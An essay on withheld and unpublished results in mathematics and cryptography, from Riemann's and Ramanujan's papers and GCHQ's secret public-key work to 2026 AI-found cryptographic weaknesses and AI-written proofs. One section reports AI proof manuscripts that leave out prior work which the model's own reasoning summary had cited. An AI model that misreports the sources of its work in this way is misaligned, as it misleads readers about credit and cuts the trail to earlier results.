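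Bernhard Riemann's unpublished notes contained a formula for the zeta function that nobody had fully rediscovered even 66 years after his death. His 1859 paper stated the Riemann hypothesis with almost no sign of how he had tested it. In 1932 Carl Ludwig Siegel published the formula, which he had recovered from Riemann's papers in the Göttingen library. It gives the function's value at height *t* on the center line as a sum of about √(*t*/2π) terms plus a correction. At a height of one million, that is about 400 terms, compared with more than 100,000 for the older method. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had found the main sum independently in the early 1920s, but not Riemann's way of calculating the correction. Mathematicians had located 138 zeros by 1925 using the older method, and in 1936 Edward Titchmarsh used the recovered formula to reach 1,041. Siegel had to reconstruct the argument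 from scattered calculations, so the contribution was partly his, and mathematicians call it the Riemann–Siegel formula.

In the year before his death in 1920, Srinivasa Ramanujan filled more than a hundred pages with about 600 formulas, mostly without proofs. The pages passed from Madras to Hardy and then to the mathematician G. N. Watson. After Watson's death they went to the library of Trinity College, Cambridge, where they sat for years, known to hardly anyone who could use them, until George Andrews came across them in 1976. Many of the formulas concern mock theta functions, a kind of infinite series that Ramanujan had described in his last letter to Hardy. In 1936 Watson published three mock theta functions that were not in the letter, but Ramanujan had already written down all three in these pages. Andrews and Bruce Berndt needed five volumes, the last published in 2018, to prove and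 explain the contents.

In the most worrying case, mathematicians relied on a proof that its author had never finished. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. By the early 1980s, specialists believed they had a complete list of them, based on a proof spread across hundreds of papers. For one class, the "quasithin" groups, they depended on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason, which some of them had seen. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project, announced in 1983 that the classification was finished. Specialists later recognized that the manuscript left a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

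For about twenty years, mathematicians cited a theorem that nobody had completely proved. The theorem turned out to be true, so the gap did not invalidate the papers that used it. But Mason's manuscript did harm as well as good, because it made a hard problem look solved and gave others little reason to work on it. An unchecked AI manuscript could also discourage work on a problem that is still unsolved.

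### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Gauss and Riemann left work unpublished for personal reasons, but cryptographers often have a professional reason to do so. In his 1987 first-hand account, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis writes that most scientists hurry to publish because "it is through dissemination that the work realises its value." But a cryptographer gets the most value from a discovery by keeping it from potential adversaries.

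James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like everyone else, he had assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, though distributing the keys was difficult for the armed forces. Then he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the two callers share no secret. Ellis wondered whether written messages could work the same way, and his report of January 1970 proved that they could in principle, using imaginary look-up tables far too large to build.

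Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. It works like this with very small numbers:

1. The recipient picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and announces only their product, 35.
2. The sender, whose message is the number 2, calculates 2³⁵, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18.
3. The recipient uses the secret primes to work out two exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 18³ by 5 also leaves 2. The only number below 35 that fits both is the message, 2.

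An eavesdropper who could split 35 into 5 × 7 could do the same. Nobody has published a practical way to factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson described another scheme. He later thought of a simpler one, in which two people each send one number and end up with the same secret key, and he wrote it up in August 1976.

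By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had publicly suggested the general idea. In November 1976 they published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with the method now called RSA. Ellis considers Cocks's method a special case of RSA. GCHQ was ahead by about six years on the general idea, less than three and a half years on Cocks's method, and three months on Williamson's, counting from his written report.

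GCHQ made little use of that lead at first. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says the agency considered his method seriously and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Researchers and companies outside GCHQ built an industry on the rediscovered ideas. Outside researchers also found things that GCHQ had missed. Ellis concedes that the agency had not anticipated one major family of schemes, though those schemes later proved weak, and he describes no secret counterpart to the digital signatures that Diffie and Hellman proposed.

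According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, GCHQ made no official disclosure until 1997. That December, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze (1997) told colleagues on a cryptography mailing list that Ellis's paper was the most interesting he had seen in a while. But they could learn only history from it, because Ellis had left out every technique that was not already public.

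Ellis wrote that he "published" his theorem in 1970, by which he meant in a classified report. The word makes sense inside GCHQ, where the report was already a contribution because Cocks and Williamson read it and built on it. Everyone else had to wait for Diffie and Hellman to publish. They and the inventors of RSA got the credit, under the usual rule that priority goes to whoever publishes first.

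### Differential cryptanalysis

Users of a cipher can benefit from a secret result they know nothing about. In differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, the attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. A good cipher makes all the possible differences about equally common. If some turn up too often, the attacker can use the pattern to work out the key.

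Researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of related inputs, in 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. They learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about the method. They chose the tables inside DES to resist it and, at the NSA's request, kept their reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method, published it in 1990, and found DES surprisingly resistant to it. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, confirmed that the resistance was deliberate.

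IBM's secret knowledge of differential cryptanalysis made everyone who used DES safer, but designers elsewhere who had never heard of the attack could not defend against it. FEAL, a cipher published by a Japanese company in 1987, was badly vulnerable. Because of the secrecy, cryptographers also spent years suspecting that the NSA had altered the tables in DES to weaken it, and nobody who knew better could say so. IBM contributed a stronger cipher in the 1970s, but the method of attack became a contribution only when Biham and Shamir published it.

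These intervals, from three months at GCHQ to sixteen years at IBM, cover only secrets that eventually came out. Agencies may hold others that nobody outside has found, so secrets probably last longer on average than the known ones did.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

In *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson (1974) wrote that the security of his scheme depended on nobody discovering a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem, and that any method of encryption must depend on something of this sort. A mathematical discovery can therefore weaken a cipher even if its software has no bugs.

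On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms or say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

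#### Who confirmed the finding

In a joint statement on 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for cyber policy, signals intelligence and infrastructure security, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies consulted the companies and assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went a little further the next day, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms. He said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not say that its own experts had reproduced the work. The confirmation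 is valuable because a national agency put its reputation behind it, but it is less independent than a second team's check would be.

The finding is easy to confuse with another that Anthropic published on 30 November. The published result concerned lattices, the grid-like structures behind some newer encryption standards. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic first shared it privately with several cryptographers. A group of them, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published an assessment alongside it and found no practical break of deployed standards. The withheld weaknesses have had no such public review.

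#### What changed in practice

The remedy, whichever algorithms are affected, is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. An organization can therefore protect itself even if it never learns what was wrong with the old method.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move and told them to find and remove several encryption methods the government does not approve. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption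 Threat*, reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition.

Some of this urgency predated the new findings. The US president had signed an order in June to speed up the transition. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption.

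The announcement taught people almost no mathematics, but it changed what they did. The warning itself was a contribution because it gave people who run computer systems a reason to act sooner. The mathematics behind it is so far a contribution only among the people who have access to it, because outside cryptographers cannot learn the techniques, look for mistakes or test whether the same ideas threaten other systems.

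#### Whether the companies should withhold the methods

The case for withholding starts from a difference between an attack on a cipher and most other theorems. Anyone who reads the attack may be able to use it at once, while defenders need months or years to replace the cipher. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supports careful disclosure for this reason. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says that it is essential when people need time to assess a discovery and respond to it. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on them.)

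Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, is more troubled by the silence. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), written the day before the companies came forward, he complains that the US standards agency had named no algorithms. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, so the public had only hints from people who might or might not have inside information. He fears that panic will push organizations into a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

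Knodel draws the opposite lesson from the lattice result. Rumors about it spread for days before its release and made it sound far worse than it was, and she concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. This is good advice for a delay of days while reviewers finish their work, but it applies less well to withholding a result with no announced end date. The lattice episode also partly supports Soghoian, because anyone could compare the rumors with the paper and the assessment once both were public.

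The case for secrecy depends on how soon others will find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, and both companies point out that other countries also have laboratories. If so, withholding the methods gives organizations a limited time to switch algorithms, which is useful if they do switch. Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge, because the names could help operators decide which systems to fix first but could also show attackers where to look.

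Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet so that it could exploit them. If it did, an earlier warning could have allowed an orderly transition. Nobody without access to classified information can answer the question. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had been keeping such a secret would be unlikely to say otherwise. The history of differential cryptanalysis makes the question reasonable, but it doesn't show that the NSA knew about these weaknesses.

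### Showing that a proof exists without revealing it

People who withhold a result can still give others some reason to believe it. In October 1676 Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz a letter about his mathematical methods and hid the central claim in an anagram. It listed the letters of a Latin sentence in alphabetical order, beginning with six *a*'s, two *c*'s and a *d*. The sentence says that one can find the rates of change of quantities from an equation relating them, and the reverse, which is the basic problem of calculus. Newton printed the anagram's solution in 1687, three years after Leibniz had published his own calculus. The anagram was weak evidence because the same letters could spell other sentences and the Latin sentence claimed a method without describing it.

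#### Hash commitments

A hash commitment is the modern version of the anagram. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. To commit to a proof, its author adds long random text to the file and posts the hash of the result. Later she releases the file and the random text, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. Without the random text, a reader who suspected that the file said only "the conjecture is false" could check by hashing that sentence.

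The encrypted answers to the First Proof problems served a similar purpose, since nobody could accuse the organizers of changing them afterwards. But a commitment shows only that a text existed by a certain date, not that the proof in it is correct.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they have a proof without revealing anything about how it works. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the idea in 1985. The computer scientist Manuel Blum gave a simple version in a lecture at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians, published as *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum 1987).

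In Blum's example, Alice has a map of towns joined by roads and knows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. She wants to convince Bob that she knows one without showing it to him. On a large map, such a trip can be extremely hard to find, though anyone can check one quickly. For simplicity, the map here has only five towns, although Bob could easily solve one that small.

1. Alice secretly shuffles the names of the five towns into five numbered boxes. She then prepares ten more boxes, one for each pair of towns, and puts in a 1 if a road joins them and a 0 if not. She locks all fifteen.
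2. Bob tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Alice unlocks every box, and Bob checks that together they describe the real map.
3. If it lands tails, she unlocks only the five pair boxes that make up her round trip. Bob sees five 1s forming a single loop, but the names of the towns stay locked.
4. They start again with a fresh shuffle and repeat this as often as Bob likes.

If Alice doesn't know a round trip, she can lock up the real map and be caught if the coin lands tails, or lock up a false map with an easy loop and be caught if it lands heads. Her chance of passing a round is at most one half, so her chance of passing twenty is less than one in a million. Bob learns nothing about the route, because on heads he sees a shuffled copy of a map he already has, and on tails he sees a random loop that he could have drawn himself. On a computer, encryption takes the place of the boxes.

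Blum showed that the same approach works for any theorem with a proof in a formal system, which today includes Lean, as long as the prover sets an upper limit on the proof's length. The claim that some proof within the limit would pass a computer's check can be turned into a puzzle like the one about the map, which only someone with a proof can solve reliably. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, a program that produces zero-knowledge proofs from Lean certificates. It worked for about one in seven of the Mathlib theorems they tried, so it is probably still far from handling a certificate as long as the one for the Riemann hypothesis.

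Blum's title refers to the fact that Bob cannot use a record of the session to convince anyone else, because he could have faked the record by choosing the coin tosses in advance. Later versions replace Bob's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, so that Alice can post a single file that anyone can check.

With such a file, a proof could be thoroughly checked while remaining completely unpublished. Mathematicians would know that the theorem was true and that somebody had a proof, and they could start using the theorem, but as with Rav's oracle, they would not learn why it was true.

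A zero-knowledge proof would be less useful for the December findings because it hides the proof but not the theorem. Here the theorem itself is sensitive, since stating it would probably identify the affected algorithm. A hash commitment would reveal neither. Anthropic and OpenAI did not include one in their announcement. If they had, they could later have shown exactly what they knew on 5 December.

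## Papers and citations as a trail for later work

A mathematician who wants to use someone else's theorem usually needs to know that it is true, whether it covers her case, and whether its method would work on her own problem. A zero-knowledge proof could assure her that the theorem is true, but she would still need the other information. Papers supply it, and their references let later mathematicians trace the earlier work behind them.

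### What a paper lets a later mathematician do

*A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (Hakimoglu-Brown, 2026) used OpenAI's October theorem about the zeta function within a day of its release. Mathematicians apply a smoothing process, similar to the spread of heat, to a close relative of the zeta function. The constant Λ is the amount of smoothing needed to move all of that function's zeros onto a single line, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that Λ is at most zero. The best established upper bound was 0.2.

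To improve on it, he first had to find OpenAI's theorem, which was easy because the manuscript was in a public repository under a title that states the result. He also needed the theorem's exact statement, because his calculation uses a number from it. A rumor that someone had excluded zeros from part of the strip would not have been enough. A zero of the zeta function with real part σ corresponds to a zero of the related function at height |2σ − 1|. OpenAI's theorem puts σ between 1/8 and 7/8, so the height is at most 3/4. The rest of his argument uses only the square of this bound, 9/16, from OpenAI's theorem. Combining it with published computations gives Λ ≤ 0.13963.

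A paper also lets readers check the proof, including later readers with more reason to care. Hakimoglu-Brown, who did not examine OpenAI's proof or its Lean formalization, stated the 7/8 bound as an assumption in his own theorem and identified the one place where he used it. Anyone who doubted the bound therefore knew what to check and what would fail if it were wrong.

The trail also helps people trace errors. While using an older paper by Polymath, an online collaboration of mathematicians, Hakimoglu-Brown noticed that one numbered formula contained a divisor that should not be there. He looked at the project's public code and found that it left the divisor out. He checked only that formula, not the whole computation, but nobody could have made even this check without the formula and the code.

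Reusing a method takes the most detail. Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, worked through OpenAI's proof and showed how its boundary *B* for the zeros depends on a parameter ℓ:

*B* = 11/12 − ℓ/4

OpenAI's proof uses ℓ = 1/6, which gives a boundary of 7/8. A larger ℓ gives a better boundary but also increases the error terms, and the proof works only while a certain exponent stays negative. Liu calculated that the exponent was at most −0.0002 at ℓ = 1/6, and that raising ℓ by 1/10,000 would add at most about 0.00014. The exponent therefore stayed negative, and the boundary fell from 0.875 to 0.874975. Liu reached 0.874957 by also adjusting two other parameters, and proved that no further adjustment of the same system of estimates could do better. The improvement is tiny, but the proof will save other people from trying to improve the boundary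 with those estimates.

A wrong citation can also lead readers to the wrong proof. Xie reports that one October manuscript, on four-dimensional Kakeya sets (sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction), cites a companion manuscript for a lemma that comes from another 2026 paper.

### What citation counts measure and miss

Authors cite work they think worth mentioning, often because they used it. A citation count therefore measures visible use by people who write papers. It is a poor measure of value in mathematics, where use can take a long time to appear. The standard journal impact factor counts only citations to papers from the previous two years, and refereeing a mathematics paper can take that long.

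In 1952 Kurt Heegner, who held no university post, published a solution to Gauss's question about which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorization. Experts believed the proof had a serious gap and mostly ignored it, so anyone judging the paper by its citations in 1960 would have thought it worthless. Harold Stark later proved the theorem himself, compared the two arguments, and reported in 1969, four years after Heegner's death, that Heegner's proof was essentially right.

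Very successful results can also miss out on citations. Mathematicians use Zorn's lemma constantly, but they learn it from textbooks and seldom cite the 1935 paper in which Max Zorn stated it.

Citation counts also depend on what a database contains. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) matched the American Mathematical Society's records with a commercial citation database. They found matches for 59% of the 1984 to 1989 papers from American institutions but only 16% of those from Soviet ones. Even among American mathematicians who had published something, the most common number of citations was zero. A result may have no recorded citations because it was useless, because nobody read it, or because the database omits the papers that cite it.

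Early citation counts for AI results can also include citations from manuscripts produced by the same model. Leech and colleagues found that four other manuscripts in the October release cite the zeta theorem, and the same model produced all of them. These citations show how parts of the release fit together, but not whether mathematicians have found the theorem useful.

### Gaining and losing access

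Better evidence about the trail comes from events that suddenly opened or closed access to a body of research. The largest such event in mathematics was the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet authorities had restricted travel and foreign publication and had opened foreign mail. Soviet and American mathematicians had also specialized in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics.

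Americans could read part of the Soviet literature even then, because organizations in the West had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but they often didn't. In a story that Borjas and Doran repeat, NASA announced in January 1962 that it had found a radiation belt with an "unexpected boundary." Soviet scientists had discovered the same belt with rockets in 1959, and the finding had appeared in English translation in 1960 and 1961.

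After 1990 the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. The share going to Soviet papers from before 1990 also rose, to 40% above its earlier trend. Americans could now telephone or meet someone who knew which of these older papers mattered. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America he thought might help. Then he asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

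People moved as well as papers, which makes the effect of access to the papers harder to isolate. Borjas and Doran estimate that 1,051 of 12,224 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet specialties to those whose research did not. After 1992 the first group published less than its earlier record predicted and became less likely to write a "home run" paper. Its weaker members more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

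It would be a mistake to conclude that access to new theorems makes mathematicians less productive. The émigrés were unusually strong, and they competed with Americans for a limited number of jobs and journal pages. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, tried to remove that effect by dropping every paper with a Soviet author. They wanted to know whether people form larger teams when a lot of new knowledge arrives, since one person can't master it all. These are the average numbers of authors per paper in theoretical mathematics:

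| Subfields | 1970–1989 | 1990–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet mathematicians strong | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Soviet mathematicians weak | 1.26 | 1.55 |

Teams grew everywhere, but more in subfields where the Soviets had been strong. The economists put the extra growth at 8% after allowing for other differences between subfields. Authors in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialized. The pattern held in Japanese journals, although Japan received few Soviet mathematicians. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), the journal version, also reports that the effect is unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in a country.

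The change in team size is good evidence that the knowledge itself, apart from the migration, changed how mathematicians worked. It doesn't show that they proved better theorems, because team size doesn't measure quality. Soviet mathematics also differs from a proof that stays unread on a company's server, because thousands of people had used the Soviet work and could explain it when the border opened.

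The First World War had the opposite effect. It cut scientists off from research on the other side, and a boycott then kept Germans and Austrians out of most international meetings until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. The fall was twice as large for those who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%. The war disrupted both groups, so comparing them helps separate the effect of lost access from the war's general damage. But letters and conferences stopped along with the journals, so the study can't isolate the effect of papers.

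In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied how cheaper access to scientific books affected later citations. During the Second World War, the US government allowed American publishers to reprint German scientific books, and prices fell. One large chemistry handbook went from $2,000 to $400. Authors writing in English then cited the reprinted books more, compared both with authors writing in other languages and with citations to similar Swiss books outside the program. Much of the increase came from researchers at less wealthy institutions. The books' contents hadn't changed and the effect didn't depend on anyone migrating, so cheaper access is the likely cause. The books had been expensive but still available. The loss from a result that nobody can read is presumably greater, though the study didn't measure it.

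### Thurston's two fields

Access to papers does little good if people lose interest in the subject, as Thurston learned from the two fields he worked in. One was the study of foliations, which divide a space into layers, like the pages of a closed book. As a young mathematician, he found a condition that determines exactly which spaces have a foliation, and he published this and his other most important theorems in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay away because, they said, Thurston was "cleaning it out," although he thought plenty of approachable questions remained.

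He later blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers shared and contained cryptic remarks that most could not interpret. He also blamed his assumption that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove.

He did almost the reverse with three-manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space close up. He conjectured that every such space splits into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Then he put most of his effort into teaching the background, through the notes he mailed out and many talks. At a workshop in 1980, some parts of the proof took him two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour to explain to analysts, and other parts were the other way round. He was deliberately slow to publish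 all the proofs he knew. Other mathematicians found their own proofs, which led to new concepts, and the field thrived.

The documentation for the second theorem was at first much thinner than a referee would normally want. People quoted the theorem anyway because they trusted Thurston and the experts who had talked it through with him. So notes, seminars and conversation can serve many of the purposes of a paper, at least while the people involved are available. Thurston also doubted that anyone would prove the full conjecture by extending his argument, and Grigori Perelman's proof in 2002–2003 did use a different method.

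One man's memory of two cases can't show that his way of writing made the difference, because the subjects were different and he was better known by the time of the second. But in *Cognitive Mobility* (2012), Borjas and Doran found something similar on a larger scale. After 1990, American mathematicians moved away from fields that received many Soviet émigrés. A sudden supply of strong results can drive people out of a field even when those results are public, which is a reason to worry about hard-to-read manuscripts on 372 problems.

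### The references missing from Astra's proofs

AI proofs can also break the trail to earlier work by leaving out the work they rely on. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. In the original announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result" for ten years or more. Mathematicians soon objected that two of the best results used recent ideas.

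One concerns what fraction of space equal balls can fill when the number of dimensions, *d*, is very large. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function gives an upper limit on this fraction if it and its Fourier transform meet certain conditions. Astra's proof determines the best limit this method can give as *d* grows, which is about 2^(−0.6044*d*). The previous record, from 1978, was about 2^(−0.5990*d*). Ignoring smaller factors, the new limit is about 40 times lower in 1,000 dimensions. The proof uses the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function of distance as a function of an exponent *s* and turns the Fourier transform into little more than multiplication by a known factor.

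Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complained that OpenAI had presented this use of the Mellin transform as its first new idea, though the same use had appeared prominently in his 2016 paper with Cohn. That paper was the first result when he typed the obvious words into Google. An hour later, he says, OpenAI's announcement ranked above it.

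The other complaint was about sofic groups. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra's proof constructs one that is not. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the Cambridge mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio traced the key step to ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the manuscript, but he blamed the company's publicity for making the problem look stagnant.

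OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. By 16 August, Miller had still received no reply. flyingpenguin's blog post *ThanksNOTgiving* says that OpenAI's paper does cite Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step. The accounts may conflict because Miller was quoting a separate document about the model's reasoning, or because OpenAI added the citation later. Either way, readers can't tell from a citation for one step that another step had also appeared in Cohn and Miller's paper.

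Miller told the magazine that the problem looked systematic and pointed to misconduct. His evidence doesn't establish that, because he stopped reading on the second page. The Mellin transform is also a standard tool, so the model could have used it without copying anyone. But other people have found similar omissions. Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that two AI systems solved the problem she contributed to First Proof in February. Both used a published technique that she had not used, and neither cited the source. She became suspicious only because the two solutions were so alike, and she had to track down the source herself.

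For roughly a quarter of the 38 families examined in the October release, Xie lists close forerunners that the manuscripts do not cite. The list comes from AI readings and literature searches that were not exhaustive, so some entries may be wrong. In two cases, the published summary of the model's reasoning names earlier work that the finished manuscript omits. One of these is about the motion of charged particles, and its summary cites a paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times. Miller had hoped that OpenAI's system was simply unable to find the right citations, but in these two cases the system had them and left them out when it wrote up the proof.

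These omissions raise questions of credit, and they also make related results harder to find. Cohn and Miller's paper contains other facts about the functions in Astra's proof, but a reader who thinks the Mellin step is new has no reason to look there.

### Whether AI search could replace the trail

Someone might reply that the trail will soon be unnecessary, because a mathematician who needs a result can ask a model to find it or prove it again. Some evidence supports this. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Levent Alpöge's report that Anthropic's Claude Fable had solved five of the ten problems within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

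This is impressive, but Alpöge knew which problems to try because OpenAI had published a list of ten that a model could solve. That list was valuable information, since Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Older papers mattered too. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of one of the ten results in 2016, and Astra's proof starts where his paper stopped. A month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress.

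A model that proves a theorem again may find a different proof. Alpöge thought only one of Fable's five arguments was essentially the same as Astra's. A new proof is welcome, but readers can't learn from it what the old proof assumed, or which later results are in doubt if one of the old proof's steps turns out to be false.

Search is also limited to what someone has recorded. Xie's use of AI to look for uncited earlier work suggests that models can repair some of the trail later, but this works because the earlier authors left papers to find. A search of the public literature won't find a withheld proof or the failed attempts that OpenAI left out of its October release. The objection is strongest for results that a model can prove easily and Lean can check, and much weaker for long proofs that depend on many others.

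### What people have built on AI proofs

The best evidence that later work can build on AI proofs comes from OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. *Authorship in the AI Age* reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the result and gave an explicit exponent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five further papers in a footnote. In one of them, Sawin and three others disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which said that any finite set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums or different products as its size allows. Another concerns how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. OpenAI had an interest in choosing impressive examples, but these are new theorems about other questions.

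The sphere-packing result had a follow-up within the month. *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing Density* (2026) connects it to a method that physicists and mathematicians use to predict how densely balls *can* be packed. The two methods are dual to each other and have the same optimal value, so Astra's upper limit also limits what the other method can achieve.

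Further work on the October zeta theorem followed quickly. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) combined OpenAI's estimates with an additional one to lower the boundary to 0.8748867, slightly below Liu's. Liu extended the approach to a much wider class of number systems in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others looked for simpler arguments. OpenAI's theorem rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of related functions that would lie extremely close to 1. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) proves a weaker bound than OpenAI's by elementary means, without relying on OpenAI's theorem.

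Besides cataloguing, Xie reused a method from an October manuscript, which proves that certain computations need very large circuits if the circuits have only three layers of logic gates. Xie combined a lemma from the manuscript with older techniques to get a similar result for any fixed number of layers. The full proof is to appear in a separate paper. This kind of reuse is harder to see in a citation count than a slight improvement to a constant, but it is closer to what Thurston meant by learning someone's way of thinking.

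The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November made some of the work obsolete, because it superseded every weaker boundary for the zeta function. Together with Brad Rodgers and Terence Tao's earlier proof that Λ can't be negative, it also showed that Λ is exactly zero. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Alpöge announced that his method extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a result that would supersede most of the other boundaries too.

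Results with carefully stated hypotheses can survive this better. *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (November 2026) includes a lemma that assumes only that a function has no real zero within a distance κ of 1, where κ can be anything up to 1/2. OpenAI's October theorem allows any κ below 1/8. The generalized Riemann hypothesis allows any κ below 1/2, so a reader can substitute a larger κ and keep the rest of the lemma.

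## Checking a proof: readers, computer certificates and unchecked manuscripts

A mathematician who builds on a theorem inherits any mistake in its proof, so she wants to know what checks the proof has passed. Sometimes she can test the mathematical object herself or check a Lean certificate on her own computer. Otherwise she has to rely on experts who have read the proof, and many AI manuscripts have had no expert readers yet.

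### Testing an object directly

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 4. For the second and third rows, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

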